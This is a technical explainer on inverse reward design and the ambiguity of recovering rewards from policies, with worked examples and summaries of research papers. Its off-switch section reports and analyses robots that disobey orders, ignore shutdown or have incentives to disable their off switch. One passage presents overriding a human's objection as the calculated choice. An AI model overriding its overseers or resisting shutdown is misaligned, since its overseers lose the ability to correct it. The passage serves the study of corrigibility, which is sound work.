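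With the linear reward, the results were about as good as when the robot could recognise lava. With the classifier, every method did worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had to assign each lava cell to one of the three terrains it was trained to recognise, and there was a good chance that it would label at least one cell a target. IRD did worse because the robot's behaviour was planned from the classifier's output, which is a nonlinear function of the raw numbers. IRD had to find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. Finding a match is much easier when the written reward is already linear in the raw numbers.

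These experiments support the basic idea, since the robot avoided a danger that it had no feature for and had not been told about. But the measure does not penalize caution, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also chose their planning method by comparing its variants on the first two conditions. No one tried to design a reward; the weights were random in the first two conditions, and the experimenters fixed them in the others.

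### Asking the designer to compare rewards

If the robot could ask Alice about lava, it would not have to assume the worst. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann and colleagues, replaces the designer's single choice of a reward with a series of smaller choices. In each query, she chooses from a few rewards the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. An IRD update follows each answer.

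Small queries can reveal preferences that the designer's free choice of reward does not. When the designer of the flight-buying assistant can write any reward, she chooses one that buys the $7 nonstop flight, which doesn't reveal that she dislikes night flights. A query can instead limit her to two rewards that ignore stops, one that buys the $6 night flight and one that buys an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the method infers that she dislikes flying at night. If she is perfectly rational, enough comparisons between pairs would reveal her whole ranking of the rewards.

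Mindermann and colleagues choose the query with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the designer's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her intended reward were known. Suppose Alice's three candidates are still equally probable, and the only routes are A and B from the training environment. If the query offers w1 and w2, she is equally likely to give either answer, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. It would still be 1 bit if her intended reward were known, because both rewards on offer lead to route A, so the gain is zero. If the query offers w1 and w3, the uncertainty is slightly lower, at 0.95 bits, but 0.53 bits would remain if her intended reward were known, so the gain is about 0.43 bits. A method that chose the query with the least predictable answer would offer w1 and w2, despite the zero gain.

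They tested this with simulated designers who made the kind of errors that IRD assumes. In one task the agent chose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and in the other it moved around a ten-by-ten grid with 20 hot or cold objects. In both, it planned with the posterior mean. The main measure was regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible return under the intended reward, averaged over 100 new environments. Small queries gave less information at first, but after about five of them, even randomly chosen ones led to lower regret than repeated full IRD. Choosing queries for their information gain reduced regret substantially further. Building each query one reward at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries and took less computation.

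In another type of query, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the others stay fixed. This worked well even when she set only one weight. But Mindermann and colleagues point out that neither type of query can reveal the weight of a feature that the training environment lacks, such as lava.

The robot can get round this by proposing new environments. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) explain that engineers normally discover a reward is wrong when the robot behaves badly in an unusual situation, and then revise it. With their method, the robot searches a large collection of possible environments for the one in which a new reward from the designer would be most informative about what she intends. In Alice's case, this would be a map on which w1 and w2 lead to different routes. They tested the method with simulated designers and robotics experts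 on a simplified driving task, in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The car's behaviour in new environments improved faster than without the method, and the current reward tended to fail in the proposed environments.

This still requires someone to have put lava in the collection. He and Dragan note that a robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated if it works in places drastically different from the environments available during development. A robot can combine the two approaches by asking the designer about dangers that the simulator contains and planning cautiously for the rest. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) pairs active queries with a policy that avoids states whose reward varies widely across the posterior.

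### A separate reward for each environment

A designer with several training environments normally looks for one reward that works in all of them, but a change that fixes the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* instead combines rewards that she writes separately for each environment. It assumes that she writes them independently, which can make the posterior too confident. In Alice's first environment, her choice of w1 favours w1 over w3 by a factor of 4.4. If she wrote w1 in five such environments, the model would multiply these factors and favour w1 by a factor of more than 1,600. But if she had copied her first answer into the other four, the correct factor would still be 4.4.

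The user studies compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing one reward for all of them. Using sliders and seeing the resulting behaviour, thirty people set the reward weights for a grid world with five environments, and sixty did so for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret also fell when the experimenters applied IRD to the single reward, so some of the benefit came from the inference, but separate rewards still did better.

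In follow-up experiments in the grid world, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains, and it mostly disappeared when each contained only two or all five. With two terrains there is hardly any trade-off to get right, and with five the designer has to consider every terrain at once anyway. The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

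The experimenters showed participants the desired trajectory and asked for weights that would produce it, so participants did not have to decide what they wanted. The studies show that people find it easier to translate behaviour into weights one environment at a time, but they do not test whether people notice what is missing from their environments.

All the tasks in these experiments are small, and the designers are either simulated or working on a simplified problem. Part of the difficulty is computational. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the original sampling methods for Bayesian IRL are impractical in complex environments, partly because they rely on carefully hand-made features. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the inference methods available then could not track the kind of uncertainty one would want in a truly advanced system.

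### When a robot stops asking

Uncertainty about the reward also gives a robot a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. If the human knows what she wants and never errs, a robot that is uncertain about her reward does best to let her decide.

Alice's robot can calculate the value of asking. Let p be the probability of w2, the candidate under which lava is harmful. Compared with the detour, crossing the lava gains 4 points if w2 is false and loses 4 if it is true. At p = 0.45, crossing without asking gains 0.4 points on average. If the robot asks and Alice always answers correctly, it crosses only when w2 is false and gains 2.2 points on average.

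Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The benefit of asking, compared with crossing straight away, is then 4(p − ε). If ε is 5%, the robot should ask when p is above 5%. Below that, it should cross the lava even if she tells it not to, because her objection is more likely to be a mistake than a sign that lava is harmful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

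According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), when the robot and the human each see only part of the situation, the robot may have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, a robot that has seen that the lava is cold may expect Alice to stop it because she thinks the lava is still hot.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modeled a robot that receives an order from a human at each step, infers her reward from all her orders so far, and then either obeys or does something else. In simulations, the robot became less obedient over time, until it followed only the orders that were best by her own reward. They consider this an advantage when the robot's model is correct. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that acts on the posterior mean gets her more reward on average than one that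 always obeys.

The posterior does not always narrow, though. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if the human's action is the best one under two different goals, the robot remains uncertain which goal she has, even if she is perfectly rational. Similarly, the same behaviour is best under both w1 and w2 in Alice's yard, so the robot still has reason to ask about lava however often she approves of what it does there.

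The posterior can narrow around a wrong reward. If w2 had not been among the candidates, p would be zero, and the robot would cross the lava whatever Alice said. Mindermann and colleagues saw that when their inference wrongly assumed the intended reward was linear, the posterior became narrow but regret in new environments stayed high. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks features the human cares about obeys too little, and can do worse than one that always obeys.

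They propose that the robot check for this while obeying the first ten orders. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if it had fitted its reward weights to that order alone. The answer should usually be yes, because some weights usually make the ordered action the best choice. There are exceptions, such as when three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no weights make the second better than both of the others. If the robot would have refused many of the orders, its features probably cannot express what the human wants, so it goes on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

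Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such arguments for deference depend on the rest of the robot's program being correct. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ points to the human and a safe alternative is worth 1. She knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. If θ is 1, the faulty robot values the action at 54 points when it is worth −50, so it ignores her orders, including an order to shut down, which it values at 0. Learning θ does not help, because the error lies in a part of the program that the robot is not uncertain about. A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which gives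 an average loss of 2.5 points, more than the human can gain in the other cases.

The check by Milli and her co-authors can miss such errors too. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, because as far as it can tell she always chooses the same action. Afterwards it performs the bad action every time, so if the good action was to shut down, it never shuts down again.

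Filan similarly worried, in a discussion with Hadfield-Menell, that a robot that calculates whether to defer might make an irreversible mistake. Hadfield-Menell replied that calculated deference is appropriate when designers have good reason to think they have identified the relevant features, which he thought was roughly true of a self-driving car. Otherwise, he said, the robot should simply defer for a long initial period. Filan also asked what happens once the robot has learned everything it can from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell said that people's preferences may change, so there may always be more to learn. If the designers had set up the inference correctly and no uncertainty remained, he said, the robot would not need an off switch. He added that it is probably a mistake to build systems that eventually behave as fully rational agents.

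This reply mostly fails to answer Carey's objection, since an off switch matters most when the designers have not set up the inference correctly. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the robot's other decisions. In his example, it would raise the human's expected gain to 0.9 points. However, a faulty robot may avoid the situations in which people can use the module. Giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would otherwise expect to receive removes this incentive if avoiding the button reduces its reward, but not if avoiding it brings even a small gain. Carey still thinks it is feasible to describe a system within the CIRL framework that has no incentive to remove or bypass such a module, even when its reward function or prior is wrong.

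## Why many rewards fit the same trained policy

Missing terrain, such as the lava in Alice's example, is only one reason we may be unable to tell which reward a policy was trained on. Even when the robot has visited every cell of its environment and tried every move, infinitely many rewards produce exactly the same policy, and some of them lead to very different behaviour in other environments.

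### Partial identifiability

For a given environment and discount factor, a behavioural model is a function f that takes a reward R and returns the policy f(R) of an agent with that reward. Skalse and Abate put two rewards R₁ and R₂ in the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂). An observer who knows the complete policy can work out only which class the reward is in. The reward is partially identifiable if its class contains more than one reward.

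How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Let g(R) be whatever she wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy in another yard. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). If it doesn't, neither more data from the same policy nor a better algorithm will help, because anything she computes from the policy is at least as ambiguous as the policy itself.

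### Changes to a reward that leave the policy the same

The extreme case is a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. An observer who assumes only that the robot takes optimal actions can therefore never rule it out. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can rule it out if the robot shows any preference, because a Boltzmann-rational robot with a constant reward would choose uniformly at random. Skalse and Abate avoid the problem for optimal policies by assuming that the robot takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action it never takes must be suboptimal. They show that without this assumption, an optimal policy does not even determine which other policies are optimal.

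Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the policy the same if the robot keeps receiving the constant forever. If runs end, the constant can change which policy is best. In the six-cell yard, the short route takes two steps and has a return of 6, while the detour takes four steps and has a return of 7. Subtracting one point from the reward for every step changes the returns to 4 and 3, which makes the short route better.

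Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which actions are best, so an optimal policy stays the same, but a Boltzmann-rational policy changes. With α = 1, the robot in the yard moves down at the start 73% of the time, and doubling all its rewards would raise this to 88%. An observer who knows α can therefore work out the scale of the reward. If she doesn't know α, she can't tell large rewards with a lot of noise from small rewards with little noise.

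Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999 as a way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a state's discounted potential when it arrives there and loses the same amount when it leaves one step later. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, provided that any final state has a potential of zero. The total reward of every trajectory from the same start therefore changes by the same amount. The values of all actions in a state also change by the same amount, so the agent chooses among them as before, even if its choices are noisy. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step of a run that never ends is the special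 case in which every state has the potential −c / (1 − γ).

The last kind of change applies when a reward depends on the next state as well as on the action. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 4 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y averages 2, as does a reward of 2 for each, or 10 for X and −6 for Y. The agent chooses the action before it knows where it will end up, so only the average affects its policy. Skalse and Abate call this redistribution. It also includes any change to the reward for a transition that never happens, since that reward doesn't affect the average.

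Skalse and Abate prove exactly which changes leave each kind of policy the same:

| Change to the reward | Optimal policy | Boltzmann-rational policy | Maximum causal entropy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant forever | same | same | same |
| Multiplying by a positive number | same | changes | changes |
| Potential shaping | same | same | same |
| Redistribution across next states | same | same | same |
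| Other changes that keep the same actions optimal | same | changes | changes |

(The entries for noisy policies assume that the amount of noise is fixed, and multiplying a reward that is already constant has no effect on any of them.)

Because of the last row, optimal policies are much more ambiguous than noisy ones. In the yard, an optimal robot takes the detour whether the weight on grass is −4 or −400, so an observer cannot tell which it is. If the robot is instead Boltzmann-rational with a known α, its move frequencies fit only −4, because how often it makes mistakes shows how much worse the other option is.

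### Harmless in the training environment

This ambiguity matters very little in the environment that produced the policy. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. An observer who has the complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy agent, and the correct behavioural model, therefore learns how the agent's reward ranks every policy in that environment. If she trains a new robot there on any reward that fits the policy, its behaviour will be as good by the original reward as if she had trained it on the original.

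An optimal policy usually shows which policies are best but not how the others rank, unless the environment has only one state and two actions. This is enough if the goal is only to find the best behaviour in the same environment.

### What happens when an action leads somewhere new

A small example with a discount factor of 0.9 shows what can go wrong elsewhere. From the start, action a pays 1 and leads to state A, while action b pays 0 and leads to state B. Leaving either state pays 0 and ends the run. An equivalent reward pays −8 for action a and +10 for leaving A:

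| | Original reward | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 1 | −8 |
| Leaving A | 0 | 10 |
| Action b | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving B | 0 | 0 |
| Total value of a | 1 | −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
| Total value of b | 0 | 0 |
| Total value of a if it leads to B instead | 1 | −8 |

Both rewards make a worth one point more than b, so they lead to the same policy under all three behavioural models. If someone reroutes a so that it leads to B, a is still the better action under the original reward, but not under the equivalent one. There, the robot loses 8 points for taking a and never reaches the state where it would have gained 10, so it prefers b.

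The equivalent reward is the original one after potential shaping, with a potential of −10 on A and zero everywhere else. Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, so shaping alone does not cause the problem. Under the shaping formula, the reward for taking action a on the new transition, from the start to B, is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the robot still prefers that action. But the observer never saw action a lead to B, so her data do not determine the reward for this transition. If she stores rewards by state and action, she will use −8, which was correct only when action a led to A. If she stores them by transition, −8, 1 and −1,000 all fit the policy equally well.

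Changing the discount factor γ can also distinguish the two rewards. When action a again leads to A, the equivalent reward makes a worth −8 + 10γ, which is negative when γ is below 0.8. The original reward makes a worth 1 for every γ.

These changes to the environment are large, but small ones can also make the two rewards produce different behavior. If the potential of A is −200, action a gives a reward of −179 and leaving A gives 200. At a discount factor of 0.9, a is still worth 1, but at 0.89 it is worth −1. If the discount factor stays at 0.9 but a leads to B in 1% of runs, a is worth −0.8. After either change, a robot with this reward switches to b, while one with the original reward still chooses a.

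Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. They measure the difference between two rewards in a given environment on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order, provided neither reward rates all policies equally. If the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old one's in even one state, then for any policy, and under all three behavioural models, we can find two rewards that both fit the policy but whose difference in the new environment is as close to 1 as we like. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes.

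These results concern the worst pairs in the class, which can involve rewards as odd as −179 followed by 200. An observer who assigns very large rewards a low prior probability, or considers only rewards with a simple form, will often do much better. But if her prior is wrong, she cannot use the data to correct it.

### Tests in which the training reward is known

When researchers train the agent themselves, they can compare the recovered reward with the one they used. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *IQ-Learn*, using experts trained by reinforcement learning on standard control tasks and games. Their method learns a single soft Q-function from an expert's trajectories, then computes each transition's reward as Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state.

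On Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forward, IQ-Learn learned from ten demonstrations. The reward it recovered for an episode had a correlation of 0.99 with the reward from the environment. Two other imitation methods had lower correlations. GAIL, which trains a policy and a reward against each other, reached 0.90, and SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for the expert's behaviour and 0 for the learner's, reached 0.72. IQ-Learn's correlation varied between tasks. It was 0.99 on the pole-balancing task CartPole, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on the running robot Half-Cheetah, and 0.67 on the video game Pong.

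Potential shaping can change a reward without changing this correlation, so a value of 0.99 doesn't establish nearly perfect recovery. In the example with actions a and b, the original reward and its equivalent give every run the same discounted return, so the returns correlate at exactly 1, yet the two rewards make different actions optimal once a leads to B. Correlation also ignores scale and added constants, and comparing whole episodes doesn't show which steps earned the reward. The test does show that the recovered reward ranks episodes well in the environment where the method learned it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that their recovered rewards depend on how the environment works, which makes them hard to use in a different one.

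Their method returns a single reward, which they prove is the only solution to their optimisation problem. The solution is unique because the problem includes a penalty on the recovered reward, such as one on its squared size. With this penalty, the method selects one reward from the many that fit the policy, but that reward may not be the one the experimenters used in training.

*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) treats reward recovery as an attack. A reward function can contain private information, such as a shopper's preferences, and some training methods add noise to protect private data. A smaller "privacy budget" means more noise. Prakash and colleagues trained policies with eight such methods on 24 versions of FrozenLake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They used nine privacy budgets, including one with no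 noise, and ran each experiment ten times. The attacker knew the environment and the policy, and looked for a reward that made the policy better than the alternatives by a large margin. Many rewards did this, so the attacker chose one with small values.

The distance between the recovered reward and the original did not depend on the privacy budget. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the noise fails to protect the reward. They may be right, but ambiguity could also explain the result. Many rewards fit the same policy, so the attacker's recovered reward would be some distance from the original even without noise. If most of the distance comes from this ambiguity, adding noise would change it little.

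The pictures of the recovered rewards are more informative. In one grid, the attack clearly found a row of obstacles. In another, it found a rewarding path along the edge but also marked a dead end in the corner as rewarding. In a third, the agent kept to the edges, and the attack recovered the rewards in the middle poorly. In the plotted cases, the reward recovered for each cell hardly varied between runs, with a variance on the order of 10⁻¹⁹, but a method that always picks the same reward from a large class will be consistent whether or not that reward is the right one.

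The distances are hard to interpret. Prakash and colleagues scaled each reward to a standard size and compared the rewards cell by cell, which can count differences that don't affect the policy as errors. If we apply one of their measures to the original and equivalent rewards for actions a and b, the distance is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2, although both rewards lead to the same policy. Skalse and Abate developed their own measure partly because ordinary distances have this problem.

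### Observing behaviour in several environments

The ambiguity shrinks if the observer can see what the same reward leads to in different environments. Amin and Singh addressed the problem in a 2016 paper, *Towards resolving unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, which appears among the references of *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The example shows how a second environment can help. Let x be the reward for action a and y the reward for leaving A, and suppose the observer knows that b and leaving B pay nothing. She sees a Boltzmann-rational robot with α = 1 take a in 73% of runs, so a must be worth one point more than b:

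x + 0.9y = 1

The original reward (1, 0) and the equivalent one (−8, 10) both satisfy this equation, and further runs in the same environment only give the same equation again. Now suppose she sees a robot with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5, and it also takes a in 73% of runs. This gives a second equation, x + 0.5y = 1, and the only solution to both is x = 1 and y = 0.

The second environment has to differ enough from the first. If its discount factor were 0.89, the two equations would be almost the same. They would still have only one solution in theory, but an error of 0.05 in her estimate of how much the second robot prefers a would change y by 5. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same error would change y by only about 0.13.

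Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity about the rewards of maximum causal entropy agents. In one numerical experiment, they learned a reward from two policies with different discount factors. The error in the learned reward was on the order of 0.1, and the resulting policies differed from the true ones by about 0.001. A reward learned from only the first policy reproduced that policy even more closely, to about 0.0001, so a close fit to the observed behaviour is a poor guide to whether the reward is right.

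This method assumes that the agent adapts its behaviour to each environment, which a fixed policy does not do. If someone reroutes a to B after the robot has trained with the equivalent reward, the robot still takes a in 73% of runs, because its policy in the starting state has not changed. An observer who thinks the robot has adapted would conclude that the reward for a is 1, when it is actually −8. If the robot trained again in the changed environment, it would take a in only about one run in 3,000. So the observer has to retrain the robot in each environment or find policies that someone else trained there with the same reward.

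The designer's intended reward is easier to narrow down when she writes a reward, or approves the robot's behaviour, in each environment separately, as Alice did when she added an environment with lava.

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, the choice of environment matters too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) considers an observer who chooses, from a fixed set of environments, where to watch the expert next. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the mass or friction of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

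They measure how informative an environment is by how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in the reward. The formal measure is the second derivative of the value of the optimal policy. In the example, if the reward (x, y) changes in the direction (u, v), the measure is about 0.2 × (u + 0.9v)². It is zero in the direction (−9, 10), which leads from the original reward to the equivalent one. No number of runs in the original environment would distinguish the two rewards. If a leads to B instead, the measure becomes 0.2 × u², which is about 16 in the same direction.

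Villin and colleagues' method first goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, and that this rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. For environments outside the set, some error may remain however much data the observer collects. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The proofs assume that the observer knows the relevant features and how noisy the expert is. If the expert's behaviour doesn't match the assumed model, the mismatch adds further error.

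### How inverse reward design uses the ambiguity

Garg, Prakash and their colleagues' methods deal with the ambiguity by picking one reward from the class. IRD instead keeps candidates that the training environment cannot separate, such as w1 and w2, and treats each as a reward Alice may have meant. The same ambiguity that makes a robot's own reward hard to recover lets IRD include a lava penalty among the candidates, even though Alice never wrote one.

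IRD has the same kind of ambiguity as IRL with a Boltzmann-rational agent. Potential shaping has no effect when every run begins in the same state, because it changes every return by the same constant, which cancels in Z(w). But scale does change the probabilities. If Alice's intended weights were twice those of w1, she would write w1 with probability 0.495 instead of 0.468, just as if β had been 2 instead of 1.

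IRD would be of little use, however, if its candidates included every reward that fits the trained policy. After a has been rerouted to B, a worst-case planner has to choose between a and b. If its candidates are the original reward and the equivalent one, the worst case is −8 for a and 0 for b, so it chooses b. With a potential of −200 on A, the worst case for a would be −179, and more negative potentials would make it arbitrarily bad. A robot that planned for the worst case over all these rewards would refuse any action whose outcome it had not seen in training.

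Alice's robot avoids this because its candidates assign one weight to each type of terrain. A weight on dirt applies to every dirt cell, so the candidates can't include a reward that subtracts 8 points for entering one dirt cell and adds 10 for leaving. They can still assign different weights to lava. This choice of features removes most of the rewards that nobody would want and keeps the uncertainty about terrain that Alice forgot, but only if the robot has a feature that distinguishes lava from everything else.

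## What goes wrong when the policy does not match the assumed model of behaviour

So far the observer has had the right behavioural model, and her only difficulty was that several rewards fit the behaviour. With a trained policy, her model is usually also wrong. The policy depends on the reward, but also on what the robot tried during training, how long it trained, what its neural network can represent and which discount factor the designer chose. An observer who attributes all these effects to the reward will infer the wrong one.

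### A missed chest and a wrong discount factor

Suppose a robot can go through one of two doors. The left door leads to a coin worth 1 and the right door to a chest worth 10, and the run ends at either. During training the robot happens to go left every time. Each coin makes going left more probable, and the trained policy goes right in only 1% of runs.

An observer who knows that the coin is worth 1 and assumes Boltzmann rationality with α = 1 concludes that going right is worth log(99) ≈ 4.6 points less than going left, and therefore that the chest is worth −3.6. The robot appears to be avoiding the chest, but it has never found it. If the robot never went right, an observer who assumes optimality would conclude that the chest is worth less than the coin.

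Other limits of training mislead the observer in similar ways. If training stops early, the robot still chooses almost at random, so the observer concludes that its options are worth nearly the same. If the robot's network cannot distinguish a full chest from an empty one, the robot treats them alike, and the observer concludes that the contents don't matter.

The two-step scheme can lead to the same mistake about the designer. Suppose Alice could have written either of two rewards. Both value the coin at 1, but one values the chest at 10 and the other values it at 0. The same two rewards are the candidates for what she intended. The observer sees only that the robot takes the coin. If the observer uses a perfect planner to work out what each reward would have led to, she thinks that Alice could easily have sent the robot to the chest. With β = 1, the probability that Alice chooses the reward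 that leads to the coin is then e¹ / (e¹ + e¹⁰), or about 0.0001, if Alice values the chest at 10, and 0.73 if she values it at 0. The evidence favours 0 by a factor of about 5,900. But with the training this robot had, both rewards lead to the coin, so an observer who repeated that training for each reward would find that the robot's choice is no evidence about the chest. This is a reason to use the real training procedure to work out what each reward leads to, although it takes far more computation than planning.

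The discount factor can mislead even when training succeeds. A robot trained with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between a good worth 1 now and another worth 1.5 one step later. The later one is worth only 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to it, so it takes the first. An observer who assumes optimality and a discount factor of 0.9 reasons that 0.9 times the later good must be less than 1. She concludes that the later good is worth less than about 1.11, which excludes the true value. If the robot is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, it takes the first good in 56% of runs, and the observer can compute an exact value, which is also wrong:

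| Discount factor the observer assumes | Later good, assuming optimality | Later good, assuming Boltzmann rationality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | below 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | below 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | below 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | below 1.11 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the Boltzmann observer ranks the two goods in the wrong order. With a discount factor of 0.9, a new robot trained on her recovered reward would take the first good, while one trained on the original reward would wait.

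Whoever trained the policy can look up the discount factor, but an outsider has to guess. Skalse and Abate say that engineers choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell which value produced a given policy.

### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

Not every mistake about the agent does harm. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones do. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the process that really turns rewards into policies. If the agent's reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ that would explain it under her model, so that f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

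1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce too.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward.

The first condition matters most because it guarantees that the recovered reward is equivalent to the real one. The second requires the model to work when it is correct, which excludes cases where two errors happen to cancel. The third ensures that the observer's model can explain every policy she sees. The fourth ensures that there is a mistake for the model to be robust to.

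"Equivalent" can have a weaker or a stronger meaning. Two rewards are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The theorems for the three standard models are as follows:

| Assumed model | Agents for which it still finds the optimal policies | Agents for which it still finds the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
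| Optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | any that take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Boltzmann-rational ones with a different amount of noise |
| Maximum causal entropy | any that act like a maximum causal entropy agent whose reward has the same optimal policies | maximum causal entropy ones with a different amount of noise |

For the Boltzmann model, the condition in the middle column is that, in each state, P(a | s) > 0 for every action and the actions with the highest P(a | s) are exactly those with the highest Q(s, a). Skalse and Abate place maximum causal entropy somewhere between the other two models in robustness, but they found no intuitive description of the agents covered by its entry in the middle column.

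All of these results follow from one lemma. A model that meets the second condition is robust to g exactly when, for every reward R, the real agent behaves as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to R. The Boltzmann model can tolerate such errors because many rewards with the same optimal policies lead to different Boltzmann-rational policies. The optimality model cannot tolerate any, because it makes the same prediction for all rewards with the same optimal policies, and an agent that deviates from that prediction must look as if it had a reward with different optimal policies.

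The middle column covers a common method of exploration, in which the robot usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise picks one at random. Suppose a robot has three actions worth 10, 5 and 0, and takes them 90%, 5% and 5% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with α = 1 concludes that the first action is worth 2.9 points more than each of the others. She correctly identifies the best action but wrongly infers that the other two are equally good.

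An entropy bonus, which developers often add during training to encourage exploration, can mislead a Boltzmann observer even about which action is best. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while action b leads to a state with three further actions, each giving a reward of 0.5. Action a is better, but a maximum causal entropy robot with α = 1 values b at 0.5 + log 3 ≈ 1.6 because b keeps more options open. The robot takes b in 65% of runs, so the observer concludes that b is better.

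Assuming the wrong amount of noise is harmless if the observer leaves the whole reward open, because the error only rescales the reward she recovers. If she assumes α = 2 when the truth is 1, the recovered reward is twice as large, but the ranking of policies stays the same. In the yard example, she had fixed the target at 10 and dirt at −1, so the wrong α could only affect the weight on grass, which she put at −5 instead of −4. With α = 3, she would have put it at −6. A robot with that weight would cross five dirt cells to avoid one grass cell, which the original weights do not justify.

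### A distance between rewards

Equivalence is all or nothing, so it treats a slight error in the recovered reward like a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced it with a distance, the one that runs from 0 for the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking. They compute it in three steps:

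1. For each reward, consider all rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, and take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Rescale the result to length 1.
3. Halve the straight-line distance between the two rescaled rewards.

If θ is the angle between the two rescaled rewards, the distance is sin(θ/2). In the example with three actions, the first step amounts to subtracting the average. The original reward (10, 5, 0) becomes (5, 0, −5), and the recovered reward (2.9, 0, 0) becomes about (1.9, −1, −1). The angle between them is 30 degrees, so the distance is 0.26, even though both rewards favour the same action. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal. By their formula, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and a right angle to about 0.71.)

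The ordinary distance between two rewards counts differences that do not affect behaviour and can miss important ones. For example, a very small reward and its negative are close but rank all policies in opposite orders. The new distance avoids both problems and also limits the damage from a wrong reward. If someone switches to a policy that the recovered reward rates at least as highly as the old one, the loss under the true reward, as a share of the largest possible loss, is at most a constant times the distance. The worst-case loss also has a lower bound of the same form, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient to guarantee small losses.

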